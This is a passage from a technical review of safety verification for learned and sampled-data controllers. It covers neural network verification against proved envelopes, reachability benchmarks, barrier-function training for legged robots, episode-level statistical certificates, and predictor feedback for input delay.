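Only the fourth change involves physics, and it amounts to the calculation above. The engineer proves each change locally, and the software extends each proof to the whole loop.

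Prebet and Platzer used refinement to shorten part of a proof about ACAS X, the collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration is developing to advise pilots to climb or descend. The original proof described the safe region in a way that was convenient for reasoning but too slow for an aircraft's computer. Transferring the result to a fast description had taken more than 200 proof commands, and refinement cut that to 16. But refinement alone cannot justify a change that gives a system new behaviour, such as a slower processor, which lets the car move for longer between decisions.

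### Handing the proof to a neural network

A neural network is too large to reason about line by line in this logic. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, therefore divide the work. They start from an envelope already proved safe and use a tool, ModelPlex, to turn it into a formula relating the measured state to the chosen action, which is true when the envelope permits the action. A network verifier then searches the set of states that the envelope keeps invariant for one where the network's action makes the formula false. If none exists, the network refines the envelope and inherits its guarantee for a trip of any length.

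Their running example is cruise control behind a car at constant speed, with T = 0.1 s. The invariant is that the gap is at least the distance needed to brake away the closing speed. An action passes if the gap and speed at the end of the hold satisfy the invariant strictly. If the cars stop closing partway through the hold, the gap is smallest at that moment, so a further clause requires it to be positive then too.

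These conditions contain squares and nested combinations of "and" and "or", but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions in a simple standard form. Teuber and colleagues built an algorithm, Mosaic, that encloses each curve between straight pieces, splits the inputs into non-overlapping regions, and passes the resulting linear problems to an existing verifier. The straight pieces can produce false alarms. Each alarm comes with a region in which the network is a single linear function plus a constant, so an exact solver can test the original condition there with little computation. For one aircraft network, a naive expansion could have produced 39 trillion cases, whereas Mosaic produced about 19,000.

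| Controller | Network | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 4 layers of 64 units | 87–300 s | Unsafe actions on about 3% of inputs |
| Cruise control, retrained | 4 layers of 64 units | 70–277 s | Safe except at very small gaps (below 0.08) |
| Collision avoidance, after "do not climb" or "do not descend" | 6 layers of 45 units | 17–21 min | Safe |
| Collision avoidance, after six other advisories | 6 layers of 45 units | 3.7–5.5 h | Unsafe |

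All these networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Some of the cruise controller's mistakes led to crashes in simulation. Teuber and colleagues retrained it twice, starting some of the runs in the regions where the verifier had found faults, and relied on an emergency brake to cover the small gaps that remained. The aircraft results assume an intruder in level flight. In one case the network advised a climb and then a descent, and a near mid-air collision followed six seconds later. Even the two safe networks had counterexamples against climbing or descending intruders.

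The same team trained a network to steer a Zeppelin around obstacles in gusty wind. It flew 30,000 steps without a crash, yet the verifier found potentially unsafe actions over large parts of the input space, which took 4.1 hours to list. Only certain sequences of gusts expose these actions, and the random wind in the test seldom produced those sequences. This is strong evidence for proof over testing, although violating an envelope does not always mean a crash, since the envelope may be stricter than necessary.

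The cruise-control study is less applicable to real cars than its subject suggests. It sets the maximum braking to 100, which in metres and seconds is about ten times gravity. The networks were also small. The largest had 270 units, and the method covers all inputs at once, which is much harder than checking the neighbourhood of one input. An engineer with a bigger network could use the same formula as a safety filter that tests each action while the vehicle runs. The network's size would then not matter and the clock would still be inside the proof, but faults would show up on the road, as interventions by the filter.

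In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) apply the same division of labour to a network that chooses a dose of the antibiotic vancomycin every 12 hours. Too high a concentration damages the kidneys, so they require the current concentration plus the peak from the new dose to stay below the toxic limit. The peak comes between doses, so this condition covers the whole interval, provided the interval is at least as long as the time to the peak. An inductive proof in the proof assistant Rocq extends this to any number of doses. The condition is linear in the dose, so an existing verifier can check the network. Rocq takes the verifier's answer as an axiom, so an error in the verifier would undermine the whole theorem.

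### Computing every state the network can reach

Most machines have no known envelope. Reachability tools do without one by computing a set that contains every state the closed loop can reach from a box of initial states. For each control period, the tool bounds the network's outputs over the current set, then encloses all solutions of the differential equation with those inputs held constant for T seconds, including the states between control updates. The enclosure at the end of one period becomes the starting set for the next.

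Each enclosure is somewhat too large, and the excess carries into the next. The computed set can grow until it touches the unsafe region even if no real trajectory does, and the result is then inconclusive. Splitting the initial box into pieces helps but takes more computing time. The guarantee also covers only a fixed period, usually a few seconds. Teuber and colleagues tried four such tools on their four-layer cruise controller. The best took 711 s to prove it safe for 0.1 s from 0.009% of the states. Their own method took 124 s to prove the retrained network safe for unlimited time from all states in the range, though it had the advantage of starting from an envelope.

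*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round of a competition that the developers of these tools run each year. Four tools attempted 12 benchmarks with networks of fewer than a thousand neurons. Three of the tools model the hold. The table gives their times to verify, and "none" means no verdict on the full set of initial states.

| Benchmark | Update every | Horizon | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
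|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 0.1 s | 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor with 12 states | 0.1 s | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | none |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 0.2 s | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | none |
| Navigation, training on sets of states | 0.2 s | 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 0.02 s | 10 s | none | none | none |
| Spacecraft docking | 1 s | 40 s | none | none | none |

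The verdicts are essentially the same as in 2025, though JuliaReach became several times faster on some benchmarks. The navigation rows show that training matters as much as the verifier. Both networks steer the same robot around the same obstacle, but the second was trained on sets of states instead of single points, and CORA verified it about 180 times faster than the first.

The cart-pole controller updates 500 times in 10 s, compared with 50 updates for the cruise controller. CORA verified the cart-pole only after each range of initial states was shrunk to 40% of its width. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the high control frequency made verification harder, since every update adds over-approximation. A higher rate reduces the error from holding the input constant between updates, but it can make this kind of proof harder.

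The fourth tool, immrax, cannot model the hold and treats the network as reacting continuously. In one benchmark, a network has to swing a pendulum into a target range within half a second and keep it there until the one-second mark. The other three tools proved that it does so when it updates every 50 ms. Under continuous feedback the same network fails, and a simulation from a corner of the initial set misses the range. Here the idealised controller does worse than the sampled one, so a continuous-time verdict is not even an optimistic bound. The pendulum's margin is narrow, however, and the cruise controller passed under both kinds of feedback.

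Many network verifiers leave out the continuous motion instead. *Closing the Loop* (2026) defines its systems in discrete time, with a fixed step and a list of unsafe states for each step. Like the discrete-time barrier conditions, a proof in this form does not cover what happens between samples.

### Networks sampled at irregular times

*Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the event triggering described earlier to a network meant to bring a system to rest at a target. A trigger checks the state at regular intervals and sends it to the network only if it has drifted far enough from the last state sent. The paper also gives a self-triggered version.

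The proof bounds each unit of the network between two straight lines and describes uncertainty in the plant by a constraint on its inputs and outputs. It then looks for a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the target that shrinks over time. Here the function only has to shrink from one check to the next and may rise in between. The search is a convex problem whose solution includes an ellipsoid of starting states from which the system is certain to converge. It also links the size of this ellipsoid to the trigger's settings, so a designer can see how much smaller the ellipsoid gets with fewer updates.

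The result guarantees stability, which is weaker than guaranteeing that the system stays inside a given safe set, because a system can leave the set and still converge. The plant is also a discrete-time model, and the irregular intervals between updates are whole multiples of its time step, so the theorem covers irregular updates, but only at the model's time steps.

### What the models leave out

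The time-triggered model includes a clock but treats computation as instantaneous, so its car doesn't move while the controller decides, whereas a real car keeps moving while the network runs. The model also assumes the bound T, which someone has to establish for the actual processor. If the car from the braking example runs with T = 100 ms and misses one update, it may accelerate for 200 ms. It then uses 6.7 m instead of the 3.3 m it reserved and stops 3.4 m past the line.

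Jitter, the variation in the update interval, is harmless in the time-triggered model as long as no interval exceeds T, but the competition benchmarks fix the period. A proof for updates exactly 50 ms apart does not cover updates 40 or 60 ms apart, and the pendulum example shows that timing can determine whether a system is found safe.

Rounding is a subtler omission. The theorem of Teuber and colleagues treats the network as a function on real numbers, but a deployed network computes with 32-bit numbers or shorter ones. Their verifier accepts a network that meets its condition with almost no slack at some state, and there a rounding error can turn a permitted action into a forbidden one. A designer can guard against this by tightening the condition by a bound on the rounding error, which amounts to adding a controller margin. *Automated Formal Synthesis of Digital Controllers for State-Space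 Physical Plants* (2017) already required sound proofs to account for both discretisation and finite precision. Sirman and colleagues deal with one case of the precision problem. Their dosing condition contains exponentials that the specification language cannot represent exactly, so they substitute bounds, rounded in whichever direction overestimates the peak.

The case studies on cars and aircraft also give the network the exact state. A real controller receives an estimate of the state, and a network that acts safely when given the true state may act unsafely when the estimate is slightly wrong. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) addresses this problem.

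The differential equations remain an assumption. In the competition's collision-avoidance benchmark, one scenario is safe if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations and unsafe if the pilot chooses the worst. A stability benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) replaces a quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them, which makes the problem easier for the verifiers. A proof about that system applies to the quadrotor only if someone bounds the difference between the two. Samari and colleagues note that the mismatch between a model learned from data and the true system remains hard to quantify.

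## The view that training and testing can stand in for the missing proof

Every proof described so far needs an explicit model of the machine that can be analysed. Such a model is hard to obtain for a humanoid that climbs stairs by feel. Roboticists usually build controllers for these machines with reinforcement learning, which trains a network in a simulator to increase a numerical reward. Many of them use the barrier condition as a training aid and then judge the finished policy by trials. They do this because a filter on the robot needs a good state estimate and computing time in every control cycle, and a walking robot is short of both. A policy that has learned to keep away from the boundary needs no filter.

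### How CBF-RL uses the barrier

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) describe this approach in detail in *CBF-RL*. During training, a filter corrects every unsafe velocity that the policy proposes, and an extra reward term penalizes the policy for needing the correction. They remove both the filter and the reward term on the real robot.

The filter treats the robot as a point q that moves at whatever velocity v the policy commands, so q' = v. The barrier condition becomes ∇h·v ≥ −γh, where ∇h is the gradient of h. As with the basic filter, a single constraint lets one solve the QP by hand, so the corrected velocity v_safe comes from a formula and training needs no optimisation solver. This saves a great deal of time when 4,096 simulated robots practise in parallel. The reward term is

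r = min(∇h·v + γh, 0) + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖²/σ²) − 1.

The minimum penalises a proposal by the amount it breaks the condition. The exponential part is zero if the filter changed nothing and approaches −1 as the correction grows. Suppose a robot 0.2 m from an obstacle proposes to drive straight at it at 1 m/s, with γ = 2 per second and σ = 0.5 m/s. The filter cuts the speed to 0.4 m/s, and the two parts come to −0.6 and −0.76. In the navigation task below, this term has a weight of 100, while a collision carries a penalty of 1 and progress towards the goal adds at most 20 per step. The policy thus learns from every unsafe proposal, not only from rare collisions.

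### What the theorem covers

Yang and colleagues prove a bound for the filter inside a simulator with time step Δt. One Euler step moves the point to q + Δt·v, and Taylor's theorem gives

h(next) = h + Δt ∇h·v + R,

where R is the remainder. Substituting the barrier condition gives h(next) ≥ (1 − γΔt)h − |R|. Let μ(Δt) be the largest |R| over the states the robot can visit. Over k steps the remainders add up like a geometric series, whose sum is at most μ(Δt)/(γΔt), and so

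h(k) ≥ (1 − γΔt)^k h(0) − μ(Δt)/(γΔt).

This has the same form as the recursion for the point on the disk. Since μ shrinks faster than Δt, the last term vanishes as the steps get shorter. Yang and colleagues conclude that the continuous-time condition can be used directly in simulators, whose steps are typically 10 ms or less. That figure comes from what physics engines require, and the theorem gives no value for μ.

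The bound is proved only for a point robot that executes its commanded velocity exactly, with h continuously differentiable and 0 < γΔt ≤ 1. It holds only at the sample instants. The proof also assumes that the filtered motion stays in a closed and bounded set, because otherwise μ could be infinite.

The bound is more pessimistic than necessary for their navigation task, where h is the distance to the nearest obstacle or wall. The edge of a round obstacle curves away from a robot outside it, so a straight step along the tangent increases the distance. R is then never negative, and the robot stays safe both during the step and at its end. Safety can fail only where a second obstacle is within one step's reach, because the filter checks only the nearest. Where the nearest obstacle changes, h has a kink and the theorem does not apply.

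A more serious limit is that the theorem applies to a controller that satisfies the barrier condition at every state, which here means the policy together with its filter. The deployed policy has no filter, and the proof does not show that the actions the network proposes satisfy the condition, so the case for the policy's safety rests on trials.

### Switching the filter off

Yang and colleagues used four methods to train a simulated point robot to reach a goal among randomly placed obstacles, then ran each policy in 1,000 random environments. *SAFTER* contains a similar comparison for a simulated quadruped that navigates by lidar.

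| Task | What training included | Success, filter off | Success, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot (Yang and colleagues) | Filter and reward term | 92.7% | 99.0% |
| Point robot | Filter only | 38.7% | 98.8% |
| Point robot | Reward term only | 91.9% | not tested |
| Point robot | Neither | 51.4% | not tested |
| Quadruped (*SAFTER*) | CBF-RL | 84.3% | 84.8% |
| Quadruped | Filter that checks the current state | 76.6% | 90.1% |
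| Quadruped | SAFTER's filter, which also checks a stopping manoeuvre | 95.1% | 99.7% |

The policy trained with only a filter did worse once the filter was removed than a policy trained without one. Kushwaha and Biron (2026) measured a likely cause in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*. A filter maps many different proposals to the same executed action, so the learning algorithm cannot distinguish between them. When they trained a controller to balance a pole on a cart, 4 of 10 runs never learned. In one of these, the filter mapped 55% of the range of actions to a single action. All four runs learned after they added a penalty on the size of the correction, much like the exponential part of CBF-RL's reward.

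With the reward term in place, training with the filter barely changes the point robot's final success rate (92.7% with the filter and 91.9% without, a difference within chance for 1,000 environments). The difference grows when random errors disturb the robot's velocity (91.7% against 87.6%), and the filter also speeds up learning and prevents collisions during training. Removing the filter from the finished policy raises the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%, so the policy learned much of the safe behaviour but not all of it. The quadruped trained with CBF-RL loses only half a percentage point when its filter is removed, which supports the claim that the policy learns the constraint. However, its success rate is well below SAFTER's, and it never reached the goal on one of two real courses.

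The tests on a Unitree G1 humanoid used no filter. The policy sets target angles for 12 leg joints at 50 Hz, while the barrier is defined on the position of the body or of the swinging foot. The robot steered around obstacles that its velocity command would have driven it into. It also climbed stairs without seeing them, including steps 30 cm high, where it caught its feet and stumbled under a policy trained without the barrier. The theorem is about a point, and a legged robot is far more complicated, so these runs are good evidence that the training carries over to a complicated machine. They are little evidence of how often the policy fails, because Yang and colleagues show trajectories and photographs but don't report the number of attempts.

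### A training filter without a guarantee

*HULK* (Dang, Flores Alvarez and colleagues, 2026), which shares a co-author, Ames, with the CBF-RL paper, uses the same method to teach a G1 to balance under heavy loads. The barrier is based on the capture point, the place on the floor where the robot would have to centre its pressure to come to a halt. It turns negative when that point strays too far from the robot's present and predicted footprints. The filter corrects the target angles of the leg joints, but the correction is capped at 30% of the movement that the policy requested. If the policy asks the joints to move 0.1 rad in total and safety requires a correction of 0.08 rad, the filter applies 0.03 rad. The filter also uses an approximate gradient that leaves out the effect of the body's velocity. Dang and colleagues state that this filter and the unfiltered deployed policy "do not inherit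 the ideal invariance guarantee".

Training with the barrier still helped. In simulation, with 10 kg on each arm, the sideways speed error fell from 0.26 to 0.14 m/s. The largest push the robot survived rose from 110 to 130 N, and at the worst moment of a push its capture point was on average 16 cm beyond the feet, down from 25 cm. Under strong forces at the wrists, however, the barrier-trained policy followed its walking commands less accurately. The barrier influenced the policy on the real robot less directly, because that policy learned by imitating two teachers, only one of which had trained with the barrier.

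*Model-Informed Safe Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion via Step-to-Step Prediction* (Paredes and Hereid, 2026) separates the effect of training from that of a run-time filter. A simulated Digit humanoid had to keep its feet at least 8 cm apart sideways while being repeatedly shoved forward and to the side. Paredes and Hereid added up the depth of all violations and scaled the totals so that the worst policy scored 1. Adding a filter to a policy trained without the barrier reduced the score to 0.23, barrier training without a filter reduced it to 0.13, and the combination reduced it to zero. The filter alone left some violations because it corrects the planned foothold, which the robot's whole-body controller did not always hit. The combination also made the robot sway more from side to side. Each score comes from one trial, and Paredes and Hereid present the scores as measurements,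 not guarantees.

Others conclude that the filter should stay in place after training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, so that the policy learns to avoid needless corrections. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* starts from the filter already on the robot and retrains an existing policy to work under it. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) gives the general reason, which is that training promotes safety on average, while a run-time filter enforces it whenever its QP has a solution. *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead builds the barrier constraint into the network's output layer, which projects each output onto the permitted inputs. This removes the QP but still enforces the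 constraint at run time. The paper's invariance theorem is in continuous time, so it needs the same allowance for sampling as an ordinary filter.

### Error margins that fail when the policy changes

Training can stop a filter from protecting the robot even if the filter stays on it, because training changes which states and actions occur. Kushwaha and Biron examined this for filters that use a Koopman model learned from data. Such a model describes the state by a longer list of features z, chosen so that the next step is nearly linear, z(next) ≈ Az + Bu. The discrete-time barrier condition is then linear in the input, so the filter remains a QP. The designer tightens the condition by a margin to allow for the model's error, usually one large enough to cover 95% of the errors in a held-out part of the data.

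The margin covered 94% to 96% of steps on fresh data from the policy that had generated the model's training data. It covered far fewer on the policies that reinforcement learning then produced. Median coverage was 31% on one quadrotor task, and the worst quadrotor policy had 3%. Coverage fell as a policy's actions moved away from those of the original policy.

The cause was too little variety in the inputs. Engineers commonly collect such data by running a trained policy with a little random noise added to its actions. Here only about 3% of the variation in the input was independent of the state. Suppose the true system is x(next) = x + 0.1u and the policy always applies u = −2x, so every recorded step satisfies x(next) = 0.8x. The model x(next) = 0.6x − 0.1u fits these data perfectly, but it has the wrong sign for the effect of the input. If another policy applies no input at x = 1, the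 state stays at 1 while the model predicts 0.6. Kushwaha and Biron found this kind of error in a real fit, where the model had the wrong sign for the effect of one of the quadrotor's four motors on vertical speed.

Raising the noise from 0.02 to 0.3 repaired the model, and median coverage on the quadrotor tasks rose to between 88% and 96%. Recomputing the margin on new data without repairing the model also restored coverage, but it made the margins 5 to 13 times larger, which left the motors too little authority to satisfy some constraints. On two simulated walking and running robots, coverage reached only 64% and 53% even with more noise, probably because the features do not capture the impact of feet on the ground. For these robots, the filter depended on a margin that adapted during training. The running robot broke its speed limit on 72% of steps with a fixed margin and on none with the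 adaptive margin.

Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) describe the same mismatch in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, for a robot arm that works from camera images. Their filter scores each action with a network that estimates future safety. If that network trains only on the actions of a cautious safety policy, it inaccurately scores the task policy's actions, which are the ones the filter must check. They therefore train it on data from both policies. With this change and a smoother measure of how close the robot is to failure, the robot completed its task safely 80% of the time, compared with 38% for a filter that switches abruptly to the safety policy. The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the mixed data.

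### Certifying whole episodes

A better margin still applies only to single steps. To cover an episode of 250 steps and eight constraints with 95% confidence, the usual argument divides the permitted 5% chance of failure among 2,000 checks, so each check may fail at most once in 40,000 times. Establishing that rate takes about 40,000 calibration samples, which would have to come from the deployed policy. Kushwaha and Biron instead test the finished controller on whole episodes.

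Testers freeze the policy and the filter, then fix an acceptable risk (5%), a permitted error rate for the test (also 5%) and a number of episodes n. They run n fresh episodes and count those in which any step violates a protected constraint. The controller passes if a controller with a true risk of exactly 5% would have that many violating episodes or fewer at most 5% of the time.

With n = 100, a controller at 5% risk has no unsafe episodes with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.6%, and exactly one with probability 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ = 3.1%. The sum is 3.7%, so one unsafe episode is acceptable. Allowing a second would add another 8.1%, which is too much. The last two columns below give the chance that a controller passes if its true risk is 1% or 3%.

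| Episodes | Unsafe episodes allowed | Passes at 1% true risk | Passes at 3% true risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 74% | 19% |
| 200 | 4 | 95% | 28% |
| 300 | 8 | over 99% | 45% |

More episodes leave the standard as it is and make it likelier that a good controller meets it.

The designer can also use the test to choose the margin. The designer lists candidate margins in advance, from largest to smallest, tests each on its own fresh episodes, stops at the first failure and keeps the last one that passed. The procedure returns a controller that is too risky only if the first risky candidate on the list passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. This argument needs no assumption about the model. The order of the list matters, though. On the cart-pole, the largest margin made the QP infeasible, so the procedure stopped at the first candidate. Kushwaha and Biron then tried a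 second list, which raised the bound on the whole procedure's error to 10%.

Of the 80 policies trained with the filter, 68 passed with 300 episodes per test, and none of those 68 exceeded a 5% risk on 200 further episodes. Most of the policies that failed had a true risk of about 3% or 7%. On the simulated walker, the filter as trained let the robot break its speed limit on only 2.4% of steps, but 80% of episodes contained a violation. With a larger margin, only 0.1% of episodes did, but the robot mostly moved slowly and its reward fell from 2,546 to 318.

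The test also applies to policies without a filter, including those trained by CBF-RL. Of 120 policies that Kushwaha and Biron trained by other methods, 78 passed without a filter and 114 passed with one. The unfiltered policy for the point robot of Yang and colleagues failed in 73 of 1,000 environments, so it would pass at a risk of 10% but not 5%. With its filter, the same policy failed in 10 and would pass at 2%. HULK succeeded in all four attempts with a small fridge and all four with a canister, but each of these results rules out only a failure rate above 53%.

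### What a bound per episode replaces

The certificate replaces the separate bounds on sampling, model error and the network. The actual program runs in the episodes, with its zero-order hold, rounding and network, so nobody has to estimate a Lipschitz constant or a top speed.

Testing does not replace an invariance theorem, which covers every starting state in the safe set for unlimited time if its assumptions hold. A certificate from testing covers an episode of fixed length from a randomly drawn start, so a controller that always fails from 3% of the starting states can pass. Risk also accumulates over episodes, and a controller with a 5% risk per episode has a 64% chance of at least one unsafe episode in 20. Stricter bounds require many more trials. Even with no failures, a bound of 5% takes 59 episodes and a bound of 0.1% takes 2,995. Every change to the policy requires a new test. Kushwaha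 and Biron count violations only at each step, so their test misses violations between steps unless someone also records the motion there. All their episodes are simulated, so their certificates apply to the simulator.

Test results can mislead when the episodes are flawed, as they were in earlier versions of this study. In those versions, Kushwaha and Biron reported a 96.8% reduction in violations on quadrotor tracking. When they audited the work, they found that the benchmark had, without warning, started about two thirds of the three-dimensional quadrotor's episodes outside the angle limit, and that the path it had to follow exceeded the speed limit on 41% of its steps. They repeated every experiment and withdrew the 96.8% claim, along with a claim of zero violations on the cart-pole and theorems that assumed the calibration data resembled data from the deployed policy. In the corrected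 study, the filter prevents every violation of the constraints it encodes on quadrotor tracking, but the vehicle breaks other limits on 12.6% of steps. Training with an added penalty on all the limits reduced that figure to zero.

The certificate also may not hold when the machine changes. A quadrotor 5% heavier than the one in training broke its altitude limit in every episode of the three-dimensional tasks, even when the filter used the benchmark's exact model of the original vehicle. The test can include such changes by drawing a random perturbation for each episode. Under this test, 19 of 20 quadrotor policies passed, with larger margins on the three-dimensional tasks. No cart-pole policy passed at any margin, because delaying the action by a single control step made about a third of the mixed episodes unsafe.

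## Whether delay costs more than the sampling period

A small example shows how a one-step delay, like the one that made the cart-pole policies fail, can do far more harm than the sampling period.

### A robot that stops at a wall

A robot drives along a line towards a wall at distance x, and its controller commands the velocity directly, so x' = u. With h = x and α now a constant rate, the barrier condition is u ≥ −αx. If the learned controller always commands a faster approach than this allows, the filter sends u = −αx, and the robot's speed is proportional to the distance left.

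If each command takes effect immediately and stays constant for a period T, the distance follows the same recursion as for the straight wall earlier,

x_{k+1} = x_k − αT x_k = (1 − αT)x_k.

The robot's distance to the wall never becomes negative if αT ≤ 1, where T is the sampling period. The robot moves at constant velocity between updates, so it cannot cross the wall and come back before the next update. For α = 10 per second, the longest safe period is 100 ms.

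Now let every command take effect one period late. The robot's next move depends on the distance it had one update earlier:

x_{k+1} = x_k − αT x_{k−1}.

The solutions of such a recursion are combinations of powers λ^k. Substituting λ^k gives the characteristic equation

λ² − λ + αT = 0, with roots λ = (1 ± √(1 − 4αT))/2.

If αT ≤ 1/4, both roots are real and positive, and a robot that starts from rest approaches the wall without reaching it. If αT > 1/4, the roots are complex, so x oscillates around zero and the robot crosses the wall. At α = 10, the limit on T drops from 100 ms to 25 ms.

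With T = 50 ms, a delayed robot that starts from rest 10 cm from the wall is at 10, 5, 0 and −2.5 cm at the next four updates, so it ends up past the wall. Without the delay, it would halve its distance at each update and never reach the wall. With T = 100 ms, the robot without delay reaches the wall after one update and stops there, while the delayed robot oscillates forever between 10 cm in front of the wall and 10 cm behind it.

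The same method gives the condition αT ≤ nⁿ/(n+1)ⁿ⁺¹ for a delay of n periods. The bound is 1/4 for one period and 4/27 for two. If the filter updates continuously and the only imperfection is a delay τ, the equation is x'(t) = −αx(t − τ). A solution that decays without oscillating has the form e^(−σt), which requires σ = αe^(στ). Since e^y ≥ e·y, the right-hand side is at least αeτσ, so such a solution exists only if ατ ≤ 1/e. For α = 10, the delay can be at most about 37 ms.

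A larger α lets the robot brake later, because at 1 m/s the filter first intervenes 1/α metres from the wall. When delay is the main limit on α, shortening the sampling period raises the largest safe α only slightly. With a 25 ms delay, shortening the period from 25 ms to 5 ms raises it from 10 to 13.4 per second, and no control rate can raise it above 14.7. Without delay, the same change would raise it from 40 to 200.

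### Acting on the predicted state

The filter above ignores the commands the controller has already sent. In the example, the robot's position when the new command takes effect will be x_p = x_k + T u_{k−1}, and both terms are available at update k. If the filter sends u_k = −αx_p, the recursion becomes x_{k+2} = (1 − αT)x_{k+1}, and the limit returns to 100 ms. The delay then affects only the first period, during which the robot continues as before.

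Control engineers call this predictor feedback, and Molnar, Kiss and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment*, combine it with barrier functions for general systems of the form

x'(t) = f(x(t)) + g(x(t))u(t − τ).

At time t, the program integrates the model forward over τ seconds, starting from the measured state and using the inputs it sent during the last τ seconds. The result is the predicted state x_p(t) = x(t + τ). The program then chooses u(t) so that

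L_f h(x_p) + L_g h(x_p)u ≥ −α(h(x_p)).

By the theorem, if h is a CBF and a locally Lipschitz controller satisfies this condition, the state never leaves the safe set, provided that the inputs already sent keep it there for the first τ seconds. In the proof, the predicted state obeys x_p' = f(x_p) + g(x_p)u(t). This equation contains no delay, so the ordinary barrier theorem applies to the predicted state, and the true state passes through the same points τ seconds later.

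The proviso about the first τ seconds is unavoidable. In the example of the car doing 22 m/s behind one doing 10 m/s, h = D − 1.8v and the delay is half a second. If the faster car is coasting when the filter switches on, h falls by 6 before any command can act. If h starts at 5, it drops below zero whatever the filter commands.

The theorem assumes continuous updates. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (Singletary, Chen and Ames, 2020) gives a version for inputs held constant over each sampling period, with a delay of n whole periods. Its program stores the last n inputs, the only past inputs needed for the prediction. The prediction doesn't depend on the new input, so the constraint stays linear in that input and the filter remains a quadratic program. If the safe set is invariant under held inputs and the model is accurate, the system stays safe.

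### When the delay or the model is wrong

An accurate model and a known delay are both strong assumptions. The wall example shows how the limits change if the predictor uses the wrong number of periods. The table gives the longest safe period for α = 10 per second.

| True delay | Delay the predictor assumes | Longest safe period |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100 ms |
| One period | None | 25 ms |
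| One period | One period | 100 ms |
| One period | Two periods | 43 ms |
| Two periods | None | 15 ms |
| Two periods | One period | 19 ms |
| Two periods | Two periods | 100 ms |

A predictor that accounts for only half the delay recovers almost none of the permitted sampling period lost to it. Overestimating the delay does less damage here, but still more than halves the permitted period. If the delay varies between updates, any fixed estimate will be wrong part of the time. Molnar and colleagues note that predictors exist for varying delays, but these require information about how the delay varies. A program can also make the delay constant by holding every command until a fixed deadline, but every command then has the longest delay.

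Predicting the state with an imperfect model usually leaves a smaller error than not predicting at all. If a drone flies at 5 m/s with a delay of 100 ms and has no predictor, the filter acts on a position that is wrong by half a metre. With a predictor that misses an acceleration of up to 1 m/s², the position error is at most ½ × 1 × 0.1², or 5 mm, and the speed error is at most 0.1 m/s. The predictor's position error grows with the square of the delay, so prediction removes the largest share of the error when the delay is short.

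The safety guarantee still holds when the prediction error has a known bound. Singletary and colleagues prove that the system stays safe if the prediction always lies within a given distance of the true state and the barrier condition holds for every state within that distance of the prediction. If the delay is not a whole number of sampling periods, that distance must include the rounding error. Molnar and colleagues add a controller margin proportional to the prediction error, with Lipschitz constants as factors, and warn that it can keep the system far from the boundary of the safe set. If the machine is unstable, an initial error grows as the simulation runs, so Singletary and colleagues design a feedback loop for their Segway that keeps nearby trajectories with the same commands from drifting apart.

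Other people's behaviour is the hardest part to predict. In a cruise-control simulation, Molnar and colleagues set α to 3 per second and the delay to 1 s, the upper end of the 0.5 to 1 s range they give for passenger cars. Without a predictor, the filter violated the safe distance even while the car ahead held a constant speed. With a predictor that assumed the car ahead would hold its speed, the filter kept the safe distance until that car braked at 2 m/s². By the time a command acted, the car ahead was 1 m closer and 2 m/s slower than predicted.

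They fixed this by assuming the car ahead could brake at up to 2.5 m/s² during the delay, which means subtracting 2.5 m/s from its predicted speed and 1.25 m from its predicted position. The following car then stayed safe, but by their formula it settles about 2 m further back than the safe distance requires. No model of the following car can reduce this extra distance, because it depends on what the other driver might do within one second.

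### Simulations with and without a predictor

Singletary and colleagues tested their filter on a simulated Segway that had to stay within half a metre of its starting point. The simulation used the full nonlinear dynamics, and the controller received noisy sensor readings through a state estimator. The ordinary filter kept the Segway in range at 40 Hz but failed at 20 Hz. It also failed with a 30 ms delay. Their robust filter kept the Segway in range, but it combines prediction with a margin for the hold and for the estimator's error, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from prediction.

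Molnar and colleagues' own Segway example had a longer delay of 0.1 s and a round obstacle at head height that approached at 0.5 m/s. Without delay, the filter made the Segway lean back and pass under the obstacle. With the delay, the same filter let the Segway collide and commanded much larger motor voltages, which a real motor might not have been able to deliver. With a predictor and a margin for the obstacle's speed, the Segway reversed to gain room, then leaned forward and passed underneath.

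In *Input-to-State Safety with Input Delay in Longitudinal Vehicle Control*, Molnar, Alan and colleagues (2022) simulated an automated truck behind a vehicle that brakes hard to a standstill. The truck's commands took effect after 0.5 s, and the safe set was defined by h = D − 3 − 2v. The controller was an ordinary car-following rule with gains chosen to satisfy the barrier condition with α = 0.4 per second when there is no delay. The rule violated the distance limit when applied to the current state, but kept it when applied to the predicted state with the same gains.

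The truck without a predictor failed even though ατ is only 0.2, well below 1/e. In the wall example the boundary is fixed, so the only harm comes from the filter's own late corrections. The truck also responds half a second late to the vehicle ahead, which is slowing throughout that delay. Satisfying ατ ≤ 1/e therefore does not ensure safety for a system whose surroundings move.

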